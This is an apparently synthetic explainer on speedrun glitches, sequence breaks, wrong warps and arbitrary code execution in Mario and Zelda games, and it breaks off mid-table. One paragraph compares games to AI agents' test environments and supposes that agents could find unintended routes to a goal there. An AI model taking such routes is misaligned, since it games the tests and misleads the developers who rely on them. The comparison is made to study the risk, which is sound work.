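# Speedrunning glitches and arbitrary code execution as evidence of hidden routes

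## How console games are searched for unintended routes

A speedrun is an attempt to finish a video game as fast as possible under stated rules. Many speedrunners compete on games from the 1980s and 1990s, and their fastest runs look very little like the play the games' makers intended. Super Mario World, a 1990 platform game for the Super Nintendo (SNES), has dozens of levels. *Super Mario in the Pernicious Kingdoms* (Forward, Limmer and colleagues, 2024) lists a record of 41 seconds for it, in a category where the player completes no levels.

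Runs like this depend on glitches, which are behaviours that a game's makers did not intend. An unintended route is a sequence of permitted inputs that reaches the goal in a way the designers did not plan. It is also a hidden route as long as nobody who made or checked the game knows about it. Players still find such routes in programs that have not changed since the cartridges were made.

### The console as a machine

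The Nintendo Entertainment System (NES, or Famicom in Japan) is the 8-bit console on which Super Mario Bros. appeared in 1985. Its processor can address 64 KB of memory, and in the basic layout that *NES Architecture Overview* describes, 32 KB of this holds the game's program. NESdev Wiki's *CPU memory map* lists 2 KB of working memory inside the console, plus any extra on the cartridge. Everything that changes during play has to fit there, including Mario's position, the enemies, the timer and the current level number. The program is in read-only memory, so play cannot rewrite it. Later games were larger than 32 KB and used extra chips to swap blocks of program in and out, but play cannot rewrite those blocks either.

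The console updates the screen 50 or 60 times a second. Each update is a frame, and at 60 a second a frame lasts 16.67 milliseconds. Almost all console games check the controller once per frame, according to TASVideos, a website that judges and publishes tool-assisted runs (more on these below). So the whole machine comes down to one rule:

s(t+1) = F(s(t), u(t))

Here s(t) is the state of the console at frame t, meaning the contents of its working memory and of the small registers in its chips, and u(t) is the set of buttons the player holds during that frame. F is the cartridge's program together with the console's circuits, and it never changes. Forward and colleagues mean this when they call video games "giant state machines". A complete playthrough can be written as a list of button presses, u(0), u(1), u(2) and so on, and the same list from the same starting state always gives the same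 playthrough.

These games are small and fully specified, and one patient person can read an entire program, but nobody can try every way of playing it. An NES controller has eight buttons, which makes 256 combinations per frame. At 60 frames per second, one second of play allows 256^60 different input lists, or about 10^144. Many of those lists lead to the same state, but the console's 2 KB of RAM is 16,384 bits, which can take 2^16,384 different settings, and nobody knows what share of them a player can reach.

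The wall jump in Super Mario Bros. shows how such a rule produces a glitch. On every frame the program moves Mario by his current velocity without first checking for walls, then pushes him back out if he has ended up inside one. When the player presses jump, the program also checks whether there is a block directly under Mario's feet. If the player runs into a wall at the right moment, Mario's foot ends up slightly inside a brick, and if the jump check comes before the push, the brick counts as ground and Mario jumps off the side of the wall. The jump check and the push each work correctly, and the glitch comes from their order. Forward and colleagues inferred this cause from what they saw on the screen, without inspecting the code.

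"Fully specified" also needs qualifying, because the starting state s(0) is less certain than the rule. NESdev Wiki's *CPU power up state* warns that working memory has unreliable contents when the power comes on, and that programs relying on them have caused "countless bugs". According to NESdev Wiki's *PPU power up state*, some starting values in the graphics chip differ between batches of chips, and even between one power-on and the next, with temperature or electrical noise. In *Console De-Verified*, a thread on the TASVideos forum, Alyosha calls trouble from uninitialised memory on the NES "not exceptionally rare". Another poster in the thread says that an NES run that has worked once on a real console will usually work again.

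Console timing can also drift. The SNES has a separate audio processor with a nominal rate of 32,000 Hz. Alan Cecil, who runs TASBot, a project that plays prepared inputs into real consoles, gathered more than 140 readings from owners. 404 Media's *Super Nintendo Hardware Is Running Faster as It Ages* reports that these readings suggest the chips speed up with age, with the fastest reaching 32,182 Hz, about 0.6% above the nominal rate. Cecil does not expect this to save a human player even one second over a whole run, but it could matter a good deal to a robot whose inputs must land on exact frames.

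Games don't always read the controller once per frame. When a game has too much to compute, it skips the read, and TASVideos defines such a lag frame as one where the player's input has no effect. Alyosha discusses 3-D WorldRunner, an NES game that reads the controller dozens of times per frame. All of this adds some unknown bits to s(0) and a little noise to F. Searchers mostly ignore both until a run that used to work fails.

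### Who decides what counts as finishing

Speedrunners set the goal of a run and the list of permitted inputs themselves, often by poll, as *Automating Speedrun Routing* (Groß, Zühlke and Naujoks, 2021) describes. A game usually has several categories, each with its own rules and leaderboard. In any%, a player goes from a defined start to a defined end by any means that the community's general rules allow. A 100% run must complete every objective in the game, and a glitchless run must avoid anything the community has agreed to call a glitch. TASVideos also has a "no major skips" category, which bans unintended skips of otherwise unavoidable play.

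Any% matters most here because its rules fix only the start and end of a run, leaving the route between them open. Communities sometimes create a glitchless category because a newly found glitch has trivialised the old run, so a game's list of categories is partly a record of earlier unexpected discoveries.

Runs also differ in how they are made. In a real-time run, a person plays live with a controller. A tool-assisted speedrun (TAS) is a file of inputs that someone assembles frame by frame and then plays back. TASVideos compares the file to the paper roll of a player piano. The two kinds of run do not compete with each other, but their makers share what they find.

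### What the tools change

A player with only a console may suspect that something odd might happen at a certain wall in the seventh level. To test this, the player has to play back to that wall for each attempt. The player's timing varies by a few frames every time, and the screen shows only roughly where the character stands. If something odd happens, the player may never be able to repeat it.

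An emulator, a program that imitates a console on a computer, removes most of these obstacles. The user can save a snapshot of the entire machine and return to it, so a failed attempt wastes a second or two instead of twenty minutes. TAS makers often try the same fraction of a second tens of times before they move on, and TASVideos reports between 50 and 200,000 such retries in one run. Frame advance pauses the game after every frame until the user enters the next set of button presses. This lets a searcher try any sequence of inputs, including ones that no human could perform live.

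Memory viewers show values that the game doesn't display. A search tool narrows down which address holds, for example, the character's horizontal position, and a second window then shows that value at every frame, including fractions of a pixel. These values can reveal that, of two failed jumps that look identical on screen, one was hopeless and the other only slightly short. The same windows show the game's random number generator, which uses a fixed calculation, so a TAS maker can choose inputs that lead to a lucky result.

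TASVideos' *Memory observing* also covers scripts and code. A short script can try input after input overnight, or set up a situation that would take an hour to reach by playing. A result from an artificial set-up is only a lead, because someone still has to reach that situation with the controller. Disassembly turns the game's machine code back into a readable listing, so a searcher can find the instruction that starts the ending and work backwards to the memory values that would bring the processor to it. A debugger halts the game whenever the program accesses a chosen address, and a trace log records each instruction as it runs.

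A single run can take years to make. In *Tool-assisted speedrunning*, Karnofsky quotes the maker of one such run, the sixth on the site for Mega Man 2, which beat its predecessor by 28.21 seconds. Several other players contributed, some of them with automated input search. The maker found one trick because he was bored and tried different positions within a pixel, and single obstacles held him up for most of a year. Later runs have cut about another minute.

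Despite these tools, the search remains unsystematic. Forward and colleagues report that glitch hunters do not typically use standard bug-finding methods from software security, such as fuzzing, in which one program feeds another large amounts of random or malformed input. Instead, players reverse-engineer the game, try to recreate a strange event that somebody once saw, or repeat one action in case something goes wrong. In The Legend of Zelda: The Wind Waker, players thought they might be able to get past a certain barrier, but it took years before one of them did it by accident, and more years before anyone could do it again. People mostly use the scripts on TASVideos to pursue a target they already have in mind.

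An emulator has its own bugs, and a route that exists only because of them is not evidence about the game. TASVideos therefore forbids tricks that depend on emulation errors. It does not require a test on real hardware, but many runs get one. A replay device sends the run's controller inputs to the console as electrical signals, and the run passes if the inputs stay in sync with the game to the end.

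### What makes a route unintended

The definition above requires that the inputs are permitted, that they reach the goal, and that the designers did not plan the route.

A player who cheats with a device such as the Game Genie is no longer searching the original game, because the device patches the program while it runs. TASVideos points out that a tool-assisted speedrun (TAS) made on a modified game will not work on an unmodified one, so anyone with the input file can check for this kind of cheating. Other restrictions vary by leaderboard, and the same inputs can be legal on one and illegal on another. ZeldaSpeedRuns' *Leaderboard Rules* allow glitches in almost all cases but ban controllers that repeat a button automatically or can press left and right at once, and they usually ban tilting the cartridge in its slot. TAS makers routinely use automatic repeat.

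Secrets that designers planned do not count as unintended routes. Super Metroid never requires the wall jump and does little to advertise it, but players use it to collect items early. An analysis on Quaddicted (2017) argues that the designers expected this and built the levels so that the move almost never severely breaks the intended order. Shinesparkers, a Metroid fan site, likewise describes the alternate paths in Metroid: Zero Mission as deliberately hidden.

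Clever use of intended mechanics does not qualify either, for the same reason. In The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time, the hero moves faster backwards than forwards, so speedrunners spend much of the game moving backwards. Following a scheme by the game scholar James Newman, Groß and colleagues classify this as making the best use of mechanics that the designers intended.

Newman also concedes that intent is "difficult to assert", which is the definition's weak point. Another scholar, Ricksand, tried to avoid relying on intent by allowing a technique in glitchless runs only if it does not contradict the game's fictional world. Groß and colleagues object that some technical glitches leave no trace in that world, and that audiences partly decide for themselves what is true in a fiction. The makers' own statements and actions are better evidence. *The Super Mario Bros infinite 1-up* recounts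 an interview in which Shigeru Miyamoto, who produced Super Mario Bros., said that his team coded the famous trick for unlimited extra lives on purpose. That trick would fail the definition anyway, since extra lives are not a way to the ending. In Nintendo's *Too Difficult Even for a Developer*, the company's then president Satoru Iwata says that many players' tricks involved moving around the map "in ways we never intended". Many other cases are clear without an interview, since nobody planned, for example, for the credits of Super Mario World to roll during its first level.

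Dragon Quest III, a Famicom role-playing game, is harder to fit to the definition. GoNintendo's *Dragon Quest speedrunners are literally heating up their Famicoms* reports that players discovered they could max out their party's statistics by saving, then quickly flicking the power switch while holding the reset button. The trick works only some of the time, so players began heating their consoles to improve the odds, usually to around 50°C and sometimes to 80°C. One player cooled his with ice packs instead. Kotaku reports that the player Hitshee cut his time from 22:48 to 22:22 this way.

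The switch trick counts as an unintended route if the rules let players use the power switch and the reset button, since Nintendo put both controls on the console. The hot plate does not count, even though the leaderboard time also depends on it, because it changes how the memory chips behave. The same presses then lead to different results, and no input file could record the heat. In the terms used above, the switch trick is a choice of u, while the hot plate changes F.

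Whether a route is hidden depends on who has looked for it. Iwata recalls that when Nintendo remade the early Mario games for the SNES, it had no dedicated debugging staff, so the developers checked their own work. Players, who far outnumber the developers, have been checking the games ever since their release. Few programs get that kind of attention. Forward and colleagues joke in a footnote that very few people can still be looking for bugs in Lotus 1-2-3, a 1980s office spreadsheet.

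AI agents are programs that choose their own actions to complete a task. Like console games, the environments in which developers test them have a goal, a set of permitted actions and a route the designers intended. Far fewer people have searched these environments for unintended routes, and for far less time. Players still find new routes in a fixed program of a few dozen kilobytes after decades, so the test environments may contain many that no one has found.

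## Sequence breaks and wrong warps

Many unintended routes are either sequence breaks or wrong warps. In a sequence break, a player reaches a place, item or event before the game's intended order allows it, by getting through a gap in a barrier such as a wall, a high ledge or a check for a key. In a wrong warp, a transition such as a door or a pipe sends the player to an unintended destination. The program lets the player use the door, then calculates the destination from numbers in memory, one of which is left over from an earlier event or comes from the wrong part of a table.

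A designer can look for sequence breaks by checking what could get past each barrier. Wrong warps are harder to look for because the door looks normal. The designer would have to know everything that memory could contain when a player opens the door.

### Items out of order in Metroid Prime

The term "sequence break" comes from players of Metroid Prime, a 2002 GameCube game in which the player explores a planet and collects equipment that opens up new areas. The first documented trick called a sequence break appeared in an online thread titled "Gravity Suit and Ice Beam before Thardus", named after two items and the rock monster that the designers placed in front of them. *An Introduction to Sequence Breaking*, a guide on the fan site Metroid 2002, defines the practice as doing things "the developers probably didn't intend", such as getting items out of order.

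The guide recommends that beginners start with the Space Jump Boots, which let the player jump again in mid-air. The Boots are in an alcove that the player can't normally reach at the start. To get there, the player stands on the back of the ship and locks the view onto a distant plant. Pressing jump while snapping the stick to the right then produces a quick sideways dash. If the player releases the lock a split second later, the character keeps flying and can land on a ledge that leads to the Boots.

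Getting the Boots early then weakens other barriers, because the designers arranged them for a player who could not yet double jump. With the Boots, the player can jump to a missile pack without fighting a boss called the Hive Mecha. The missiles open the door to the Morph Ball, another key item, and jumping across the pit in front of it avoids triggering the fight there.

In the Japanese, European and Australian releases, and in a later North American one, the trick needs a different target. Players lock onto a creature hanging in a nearby room, then back over a cliff and return to the ship without losing the lock. The dash works as before.

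Players use the term more loosely than the definition above allows. Wikitroid's *Sequence Breaking* notes that these breaks often rely on glitches but sometimes need only creative thinking. One of its examples is beating the boss Ridley before the boss Kraid in Metroid: Zero Mission. If the designers hid that game's alternate paths on purpose, as Shinesparkers maintains, some of its so-called sequence breaks are intended routes.

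### Super Mario 64 without stars

In Super Mario 64, a 1996 Nintendo 64 game and the first Mario game in 3-D, Mario explores a castle whose rooms lead to levels, and he collects up to 120 stars. Some doors stay shut until he has enough stars, and the staircase to the final level is endless for a player with fewer than 70. Players lowered the number they needed from 70 to 16, then to 1 and finally to 0. For the 0 Star category, Forward and colleagues list a record of 6 minutes 20 seconds, set by Suigi in April 2023.

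The 16-star route depends on a yellow rabbit called MIPS. While Mario holds the rabbit with his back to a wall, the program checks that he is inside the level. When he puts it down, the program moves him back a few pixels, because his figure is bigger with the rabbit than without it. The program doesn't check for walls during this move, so Mario can pass through a locked door. MIPS appears once Mario has 15 stars, while the door normally needs 30. Mario then needs one star from the level behind the door, which makes 16.

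The backwards long jump removed the rest. A long jump multiplies Mario's forward speed by 1.5, and if the result is above 48, the program cuts it to 48. Backward speed is stored as a negative number, so it is never above 48 and the limit never applies. On a staircase Mario lands again almost at once, and a player who taps the jump button quickly can repeat the multiplication. Ten jumps would raise the speed by a factor of almost 58 if nothing slowed him in between.

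The program tests for walls at only a few points along Mario's path in each frame, so at high enough speed he can pass through a door by being in front of it at one test and behind it at the next. Speed gets him past the endless staircase in a similar way. The staircase seems endless because the program moves Mario back down whenever he touches a certain stretch, but if he is fast enough he passes over it without touching it.

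Checks can also come too late. The character Koopa the Quick races Mario to a flagpole, and the race starts when Mario comes near. If Mario is in the air at that moment, the timer doesn't start until he lands. Players found a chain of cannons that let him reach the flagpole without landing, so the game records a winning time of zero seconds.

In other cases the program checks the wrong numbers. Forward and colleagues explain that Super Mario 64 stores Mario's position as a 32-bit number with a fractional part, but converts it to a 16-bit whole number to test for collisions. A 16-bit number has only 65,536 values, so the test treats positions 65,536 units apart as the same. Mario can therefore stand far outside the level as if its floors were there too. Players call these distant copies of a level parallel universes. Building up enough speed to reach them can take 12 hours, which makes them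 useless for a fast run, but players competing to finish with the fewest button presses do use them.

### The Minus World

The most famous wrong warp in Super Mario Bros. starts with a clip through a wall, so it also needs a failed barrier. The game's levels run from 1-1 to 8-4, where the first number is the world. Level 1-2 ends at a sideways pipe that leads back to the surface. The room beyond it is a warp zone, with three pipes to worlds 4, 3 and 2. Players normally reach the warp zone by running along the top of the ceiling. As the room scrolls into view, a welcome message appears, with a world number above each pipe.

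Super Mario Wiki's *Minus World* describes how to reach the warp zone through the wall instead. Mario must be large. The player breaks most of the ceiling bricks near the exit pipe but leaves one, then faces left and jumps backwards into its lower left corner. Mario slides through the wall and arrives in the warp zone before the message has appeared. At least one pixel of the first pipe must be on screen, or he is stuck there until time runs out.

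If Mario now goes down the left or right pipe, he arrives in a level that the screen labels " -1". *Super Mario Bros' Glitch World* (Boudreau, 2016) rejects the common theory that this happens because the pipes have no numbers yet, and *the minus world explained v2.0* (doppelganger, 2024) traces the cause through the game's machine code.

The program keeps the destinations of all three warp zones in one table:

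| Row | Left pipe | Middle pipe | Right pipe | Where the designers used it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 | End of 1-2 |
| 1 | 36 | 5 | 36 | End of 4-2 |
| 2 | 8 | 7 | 6 | Hidden area of 4-2 |

The warp zone at the end of 4-2 has only a middle pipe. The program also uses each entry as the number of the picture to draw above the pipe, and picture 36 is blank. The designers needed an empty space on either side of the 5, so they set both of those entries to 36.

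One variable in memory, here called w, controls which row applies. When w is 0, pipes work normally. The three warp zones set it to 4, 5 or 6. When Mario enters a pipe and w is not 0, the program keeps only the last two binary digits of w, which has the same effect as taking the remainder after division by 4:

row = w mod 4

So 4, 5 and 6 give rows 0, 1 and 2, as the designers wanted.

Level 1-2 changes the variable w twice. The screen stops scrolling at the exit pipe, and an invisible object restarts the scrolling so that a player on the ceiling can continue. That object also adds 1 to w. Further right, another object sets w to 4 and displays the welcome message. A player who comes through the wall can enter a pipe before this second change, while w is still 1. Since 1 mod 4 is 1, the program reads row 1, where the left pipe leads to world 36.

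At that point, the pipe has a destination that belongs to another room. If w had stayed at 0, the warp pipes would have led back to the surface, and doppelganger believes the programmers added the 1 to prevent this. Any nonzero value would have worked, but 1 also happens to select the second row.

The invisible object was probably meant only for players on the ceiling. doppelganger reads its test as a clumsy attempt to check whether Mario is at the top of the screen. The test combines the two bytes of his height with an AND instruction, which keeps only the binary digits that are 1 in both. While Mario is on the screen, the upper byte is 1, so the test succeeds whenever his height in pixels is even, or on about half of all frames. TheTVDB's listing for a 2022 video, *New Discovery for Minus World in Super Mario Bros!*, summarises the video's finding that the warp zones do not work as designed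 and gives a patch that replaces the AND with a comparison.

World 36 doesn't exist, but the program loads a level for it anyway. It counts worlds from 0, so it stores 36 as 35 and looks up entry 35 in a list of eight worlds. That entry is past the end of the list, in the list of levels that follows it in memory, and the byte there is 51. The program then looks up entry 51 in the list of levels, which has only 36 entries, so it reads a 1 from a third table that holds addresses of enemy data. It therefore loads level 1 in the game's internal numbering, a working underwater level that players know as 2-2 and 7-2.

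Mario can't leave this level, though. Each level's data contains markers that set where its exit pipe leads, and a marker takes effect only if its world number matches the current world. That number has three binary digits, enough for worlds 1 to 8. No marker can match world 36, so the stored destination remains the level he is already in, and the pipe at the end takes him back to the start.

On the cartridge, the Minus World does not lead to the ending. The middle pipe leads to world 5, which is further than a player can normally get from 1-2. Taking it doesn't help a speedrunner, because it skips the warp zone in 4-2 that leads to world 8.

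### The same trick in other versions

Nintendo also sold Super Mario Bros. for the Famicom Disk System (FDS), a disk add-on for its 8-bit console. Players reach the Minus World there with the same clip and pipe, but the disk version loads different level data. World -1 is a copy of 5-3 in which Mario swims through the air past floating princesses and a headless Bowser, the game's final enemy. The level ends with a flagpole, so Mario can finish it. World -2 is a copy of 7-3, and world -3 is a copy of the castle level 4-4.

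In the disk version of Super Mario Bros., level -3 ends with the message that the princess is in another castle. The game still returns to the title screen and unlocks the harder second quest, because the program treats any castle from world 8 upwards as the end of the game. Players can therefore finish the game through the minus world on the disk, although it is a dead end on the cartridge.

*Submission #1329* (Phil, 2006) is a tool-assisted run that uses this route and lasts 2 minutes 58.20 seconds. Phil wrote that players had heard rumours of worlds beyond -1 and seen hoaxes. Some players objected that a run should have to rescue the princess, and Phil replied that he had saved two of them. TASVideos published the run as a demonstration, separate from the cartridge record. Bisqwit, one of the site's editors, called the differences between the versions "completely unintentional". According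 to Super Mario Wiki, a Japanese video guide had shown the disk version's Minus World as early as 1986, yet one community was still debating rumours about the game twenty years later. Players have since used the Minus World as a step towards arbitrary code execution, in which the processor runs instructions the player has written into memory.

One way Nintendo dealt with the trick, in the arcade version VS. Super Mario Bros., was to remove some of the bricks that players clipped through above the exit pipe. The faulty destination, an endless underwater level that resembles part of 6-2, stayed in the game. Players still reached it by clipping through the bricks below the pipe or through the pipe itself. Another method is to move Mario to the right edge of the screen without scrolling the warp zone fully into view.

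The remakes Super Mario All-Stars and Super Mario Bros. Deluxe remove this wrong warp by correcting the destination, so the pipe leads to 4-1 even if Mario comes through the wall. Nintendo World Championships: NES Edition (2024) runs the original game in an emulator. In certain challenges, it detects the wall clip and rewinds the player to an earlier point while the clock keeps running.

### The wrong warp in Ocarina of Time

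The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time, a 1998 Nintendo 64 game, uses addition to calculate where to send the player. ZeldaSpeedRuns' *Wrong Warp Explained* describes a table of 1,556 records, each specifying a scene to load and a position within it. Every ordinary entrance has at least four consecutive records, one for each combination of child or adult and day or night. If a cutscene (a short scripted scene) can play on arrival, more records follow for it.

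The program therefore needs two numbers. The base index gives the first record of a group, and an offset selects a record within it. CloudModding's *Entrance Table* sets out the rule. Without a cutscene, the offset starts at 0 and grows by 1 at night and by 2 if the hero, Link, is an adult. With a cutscene, the time of day and Link's age no longer count:

final index = base index + 4 + cutscene number

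Adding 4 skips the ordinary records. The routine that CloudModding describes does not check whether the sum still falls within the same group. The designers did not need this check as long as every cutscene number came with a base index that had enough records after it.

A player can separate the two numbers at the end of the first dungeon, which lies inside a giant tree called the Deku Tree. After Link beats the boss, a column of blue light appears. When he steps into it, it holds him in place and a timer starts. At the end of the timer, the program stores a base index of 00EE and a cutscene number of 1. These are hexadecimal numbers, which count in sixteens and use the letters A to F for ten to fifteen. The sum is:

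00EE + 4 + 1 = 00F3

Record 00F3 puts Link in Kokiri Forest, outside the tree, and the correct cutscene plays.

For the wrong warp, the player uses another glitch, known as Ocarina Items, to keep control of Link inside the light. It involves catching bugs or a fish in a bottle and then pressing two item buttons in mid-air. Link can now walk to the boss room's door while the timer runs. If he opens the door on exactly the right frame, the door replaces the base index with its own, 0252, for the way back into the dungeon. It does not touch the cutscene number, which is still 1. The program adds them up as before:

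0252 + 4 + 1 = 0257

In decimal this is 594 + 5 = 599. In ZeldaSpeedRuns' *Entrance Table*, the group for the Deku Tree door starts at hexadecimal 0252 (594) and the next one starts at 0256 (598), so the sum falls in the next group. That group belongs to the collapsing tower of Ganon's Castle, which Link normally escapes shortly before the final fight, but here he arrives as a child after a single dungeon.

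The same sum predicts other wrong warps. ZeldaSpeedRuns' *Wrong Warp* lists where players end up if they leave a boss room by its door or die there on the right frame. Dying this way sets the base index to the dungeon's main entrance. A poster on the TASVideos forum gives the cutscene number as 1 for the Deku Tree and Dodongo's Cavern, and 3 for the Fire Temple. The program therefore adds 5 in the first two dungeons and 7 in the third.

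| Dungeon and way out | Base index | Added | Sum | Group in which the sum falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deku Tree, door | 0252 | 5 | 0257 | 0256, collapsing tower |
| Dodongo's Cavern, door | 00C5 | 5 | 00CA | 00C9, a house in Kokiri Forest |
| Fire Temple, door | 0175 | 7 | 017C | 0179, collapsing tower |
| Deku Tree, death | 0000 | 5 | 0005 | 0004, Dodongo's Cavern |
| Dodongo's Cavern, death | 0004 | 5 | 0009 | 0008, Gerudo Training Grounds |
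| Fire Temple, death | 0165 | 7 | 016C | 0169, Forest Temple |

All six results match the list of observed destinations. The path from the Deku Tree to the collapsing tower exists because the two groups are next to each other in a table, not because anyone at Nintendo designed it.

The game can still crash on arrival, because the program tries to play a cutscene. Some scenes have their own list of cutscenes, and if the number is not on that list, the program reads past the end of the list and the game crashes. The excerpted rows of ZeldaSpeedRuns' *Warp Results by Scene* show many such crashes, and Zora River and Lots 'o Pots crash with every number shown.

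The collapsing tower has no such list. The program never clears the address of the last cutscene, so in the tower it plays whatever is at that address. Depending on what memory holds, the game may carry on normally, repeat the old cutscene, hang or crash. The player Swordless Link had to plan for this in a tool-assisted run that he described on TASVideos. To return to the start of the dungeon, he let the boss kill Link rather than reset the console, because a reset plays the title sequence, which counts as a cutscene.

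Swordless Link credits the players r0bd0g and sockfolder with finding the warp, which let his run skip the adult half of the game. He writes in his notes that the last cutscene viewed determines the destination. Someone corrects him in the same thread, explaining that the door and the pending cutscene number determine the destination, and the last cutscene affects only what happens on arrival. He had completed the run despite misunderstanding its main trick, because his explanation still led him to take the right steps.

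Temporary flags for things like switches and broken pots also persist through the warp, because the program uses the same memory for them in every scene and leaving by the boss door doesn't reset them. If the player has knocked down a certain ladder in the Deku Tree, one of the gates in the collapsing tower is already open, because both use the same flag.

Players can't choose the cutscene number freely with this method because each dungeon's blue light sets its own. In *Using Glitches for… Speedrunning?*, Reid (2026) describes a later route that uses code execution to set both the exit and the cutscene number and warp straight to the credits.

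### Levels past the end of a world

Super Mario Bros.: The Lost Levels, the 1986 Japanese sequel to Super Mario Bros., yielded a new set of glitched levels decades after its release. Glagowski reports on the news site Nintendo Wire that the speedrunner Kosmic reached them without modifying the game or using a cheat device.

The object that ends a level determines whether the level number or the world number goes up. If Mario touches a flagpole, the program adds 1 to the level number, so 1-1 leads to 1-2. If he touches the axe at the end of a castle, the program moves him on to the next world. Each world normally has four levels and the fourth is a castle, so the program relies on the axe to keep the level number from going above 4.

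Kosmic used a trick similar to the Minus World to restart the world he was in while keeping the level number. This put him in levels that end with a flagpole while the level counter was already at the value for a castle. In World B, one of the game's extra worlds, he touched the flagpole and went on to B-5, a level the designers never made. He repeated this through several loops and got as far as B-M before the game broke down. The display continues with letters after 9, so B-M would be level 22.

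Glagowski explains that the game starts to recycle levels from the next world, though with strange colours and graphics. This resembles the overrun in Ocarina of Time, where a number too large for its own group selects an entry from the next group.

The original Super Mario Bros. stores the world and the level in one byte each, which allows 256 × 256 = 65,536 combinations, but the designers built only 32 levels. Super Mario Wiki describes some of the other combinations as black screens, endless corridors and instant deaths. World 36 is the only extra world that players can reach by legitimate play in the original versions. To reach others, some players start the game Tennis, swap the cartridges with the power on and then continue from the title screen. Super Mario Bros. then reads its last world number from a byte that Tennis uses to count footsteps. The game is using a leftover value, but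 swapping cartridges is not an input to the game, and it can damage the console.

In a 1986 magazine interview, Miyamoto said that the commotion over a glitched World 9 had inspired the World 9 in Nintendo's The Lost Levels, where ordinary landscapes have underwater physics. The remakes corrected the Minus World pipe but still contain glitched levels. GamesRadar+'s *Discovering new Super Mario Bros levels that have secretly been accessible* reports that speedrunners and glitch hunters have found a series of them in Super Mario All-Stars.

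### The flaws behind 237 Mario glitches

To find out how common different kinds of flaw are, Forward and colleagues took 237 glitches in four games from Super Mario Wiki and assigned each one to a type of software weakness. Most of the types came from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue that security engineers use. They then grouped the types under a broader scheme, the Seven Pernicious Kingdoms, which has eight classes despite its name. Two classes, security features and encapsulation (how parts of a program are kept separate), had no glitches.

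| Class | Super Mario Bros. | Super Mario Bros. 3 | Super Mario World | Super Mario 64 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time and state: events in the wrong order, old values left behind | 9 | 22 | 14 | 62 | 107 |
| Errors: bad handling of exceptional situations | 4 | 11 | 6 | 25 | 46 |
| Input and representation: numbers or list positions out of range | 16 | 15 | 5 | 6 | 42 |
| Code quality: missing or incomplete logic | 2 | 5 | 9 | 5 | 21 |
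| Environment: badly built levels | 1 | 1 | 2 | 16 | 20 |
| Misuse of the program's own functions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 32 | 54 | 36 | 115 | 237 |

The time and state category accounts for 45% of the glitches. Its largest type, with 32 cases, is incomplete cleanup, where a value remains set after the situation it applied to has ended. In Super Mario Bros. 3, for example, a player who uses a warp whistle while on a boat can afterwards walk on the sea, apparently because the program did not clear the value that lets Mario cross water. The leftover cutscene number in Ocarina of Time is the same kind of fault.

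Another 17 cases, all in Super Mario 64, are faults in which the program checks something and acts on the result too late, like the door trick with the rabbit. The same game has 16 of the 20 cases of badly defined boundaries, such as a gate that Mario can get through with a push from an explosion. A 3-D world gives players many more angles from which to approach a barrier. Both kinds of fault can allow sequence breaks.

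The catalogue lacked seven of the types the researchers needed, including the bad boundary and corrections that make things worse. In Super Mario Bros., the push that normally frees Mario from a wall sends him through to the far side if he turns round just before he goes in. The researchers point out that an earlier study of 751 glitches in 155 games, by Bainbridge and Bainbridge, had a category similar to the bad boundary, so at least that flaw is not unique to Mario.

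The share of input and representation flaws falls from 50% in Super Mario Bros. to 5% in Super Mario 64. Forward and colleagues suggest that the programmers gained experience and moved from assembly language to C, which makes simple mistakes less likely. The counts only partly support this, because Super Mario Bros. and Super Mario Bros. 3, both written in assembly, have 16 and 15 such glitches. The share fell between those two games because players had recorded more glitches of other kinds.

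The researchers also attribute the rise in time and state flaws to the growth of the programs. Super Mario Bros. has just over 8,000 lines of code, and a reconstruction of Super Mario 64 has more than 600,000. The number of listed glitches rose far less, from 32 to 115. But the lists include only glitches that players found and recorded, so the counts depend on how people searched as well as how many flaws there are. Many of the listed glitches are also harmless and don't help players reach the ending.

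The researchers judged every glitch, including the wall jump, by how it looked in play. They reproduced all but three of the glitches in the first three games. They lacked the skill to reproduce any in Super Mario 64, so they relied on other people's demonstrations. Appearances can be misleading, though, and players long wrongly blamed the Minus World on the missing numbers above the pipes.

According to Forward and colleagues, one reason games produce so many strange results is that developers would rather keep a game running than let it crash and destroy the player's progress. Other software often rejects an unusual action or stops with an error. Super Mario Bros., for example, never checks whether world 36 exists, so the player enters a playable underwater level.

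## Arbitrary code execution: play that becomes a program

Some out-of-range numbers only load a strange level, but others send the processor to a place in memory where the player has written instructions by playing the game. This is arbitrary code execution (ACE), and players call the instructions the payload.

ACE requires the player to control some bytes in memory and a fault in the game that makes the processor read those bytes as instructions. Every game gives the player control over some bytes. In a Mario game, for example, moving Mario changes the byte that holds his position, and collecting a coin changes the coin count. The difficult part is getting the processor to read such bytes as instructions.

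### Bytes that are both data and code

The processor keeps the address of its next instruction in a register called the program counter. It fetches the byte at that address, carries out the instruction, moves the counter past it and starts again. A jump instruction puts a different address in the counter.

These consoles don't mark bytes as program or data. ZeldaSpeedRuns' *SRM Primer* notes that newer machines such as the Nintendo 3DS have protections against running code from writable memory, and that the Nintendo 64 has none. The NES and SNES have none either.

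The same byte can therefore be both a stored value and an instruction. A Mario game stores 96 coins as 60 in hexadecimal, which is also the instruction to end a routine and return to where it was called. It stores three lives as 02, because the counter leaves out the life in play, and the processor freezes if it runs 02 as an instruction. In *Submission #9613* (2025), alexyweb, threecreepio and colleagues mention a way of running code in The Lost Levels that needs 96 coins and any number of lives except three.

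The program counter often goes wrong at a jump table, which is a list of addresses of routines. In Super Mario Bros., every kind of enemy has an ID number, and the program uses jump tables to find the routine for each one. *SuperMarioBros Disassembly*, by doppelganger and McFadden, lists the 13 instructions that do the lookup. They double the ID number, because each address takes up two bytes, then read the two bytes at that offset in the table and jump to the address they form. They don't check whether the table is long enough to have an entry for that number.

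One of these tables has six addresses. The next two bytes in memory are 60 and A0, which belong to the code that follows. This processor stores the low byte of an address first, so if the program looked up a seventh address, it would get A060 and continue running from there. This doesn't happen in normal play because the designers used only IDs that the table covers. A player who can get some other ID into memory may be able to send the processor outside the program.

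### The Lost Levels, byte by byte

In March 2025, a player called LuigiSidekick was playing The Lost Levels casually and crashed it in 8-4, the last level of the main game. GamesRadar+'s *Super Mario Bros 2 player crashes the game casually posts the clip* reports that the clip was online for several weeks before speedrunners noticed it. Simplistic6502 found it on 28 March and traced the cause of the crash. On 1 April, alexyweb submitted a tool-assisted run of the disk version that uses the fault to finish the game in 7 minutes 44.818 seconds.

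The game keeps its enemies in six slots, numbered 0 to 5. Part of the memory for them looks like this:

| Address | Contents |
|---|---|
| 0F to 14 | One flag for each slot, 00 if the slot is free |
| 15 | Unused |
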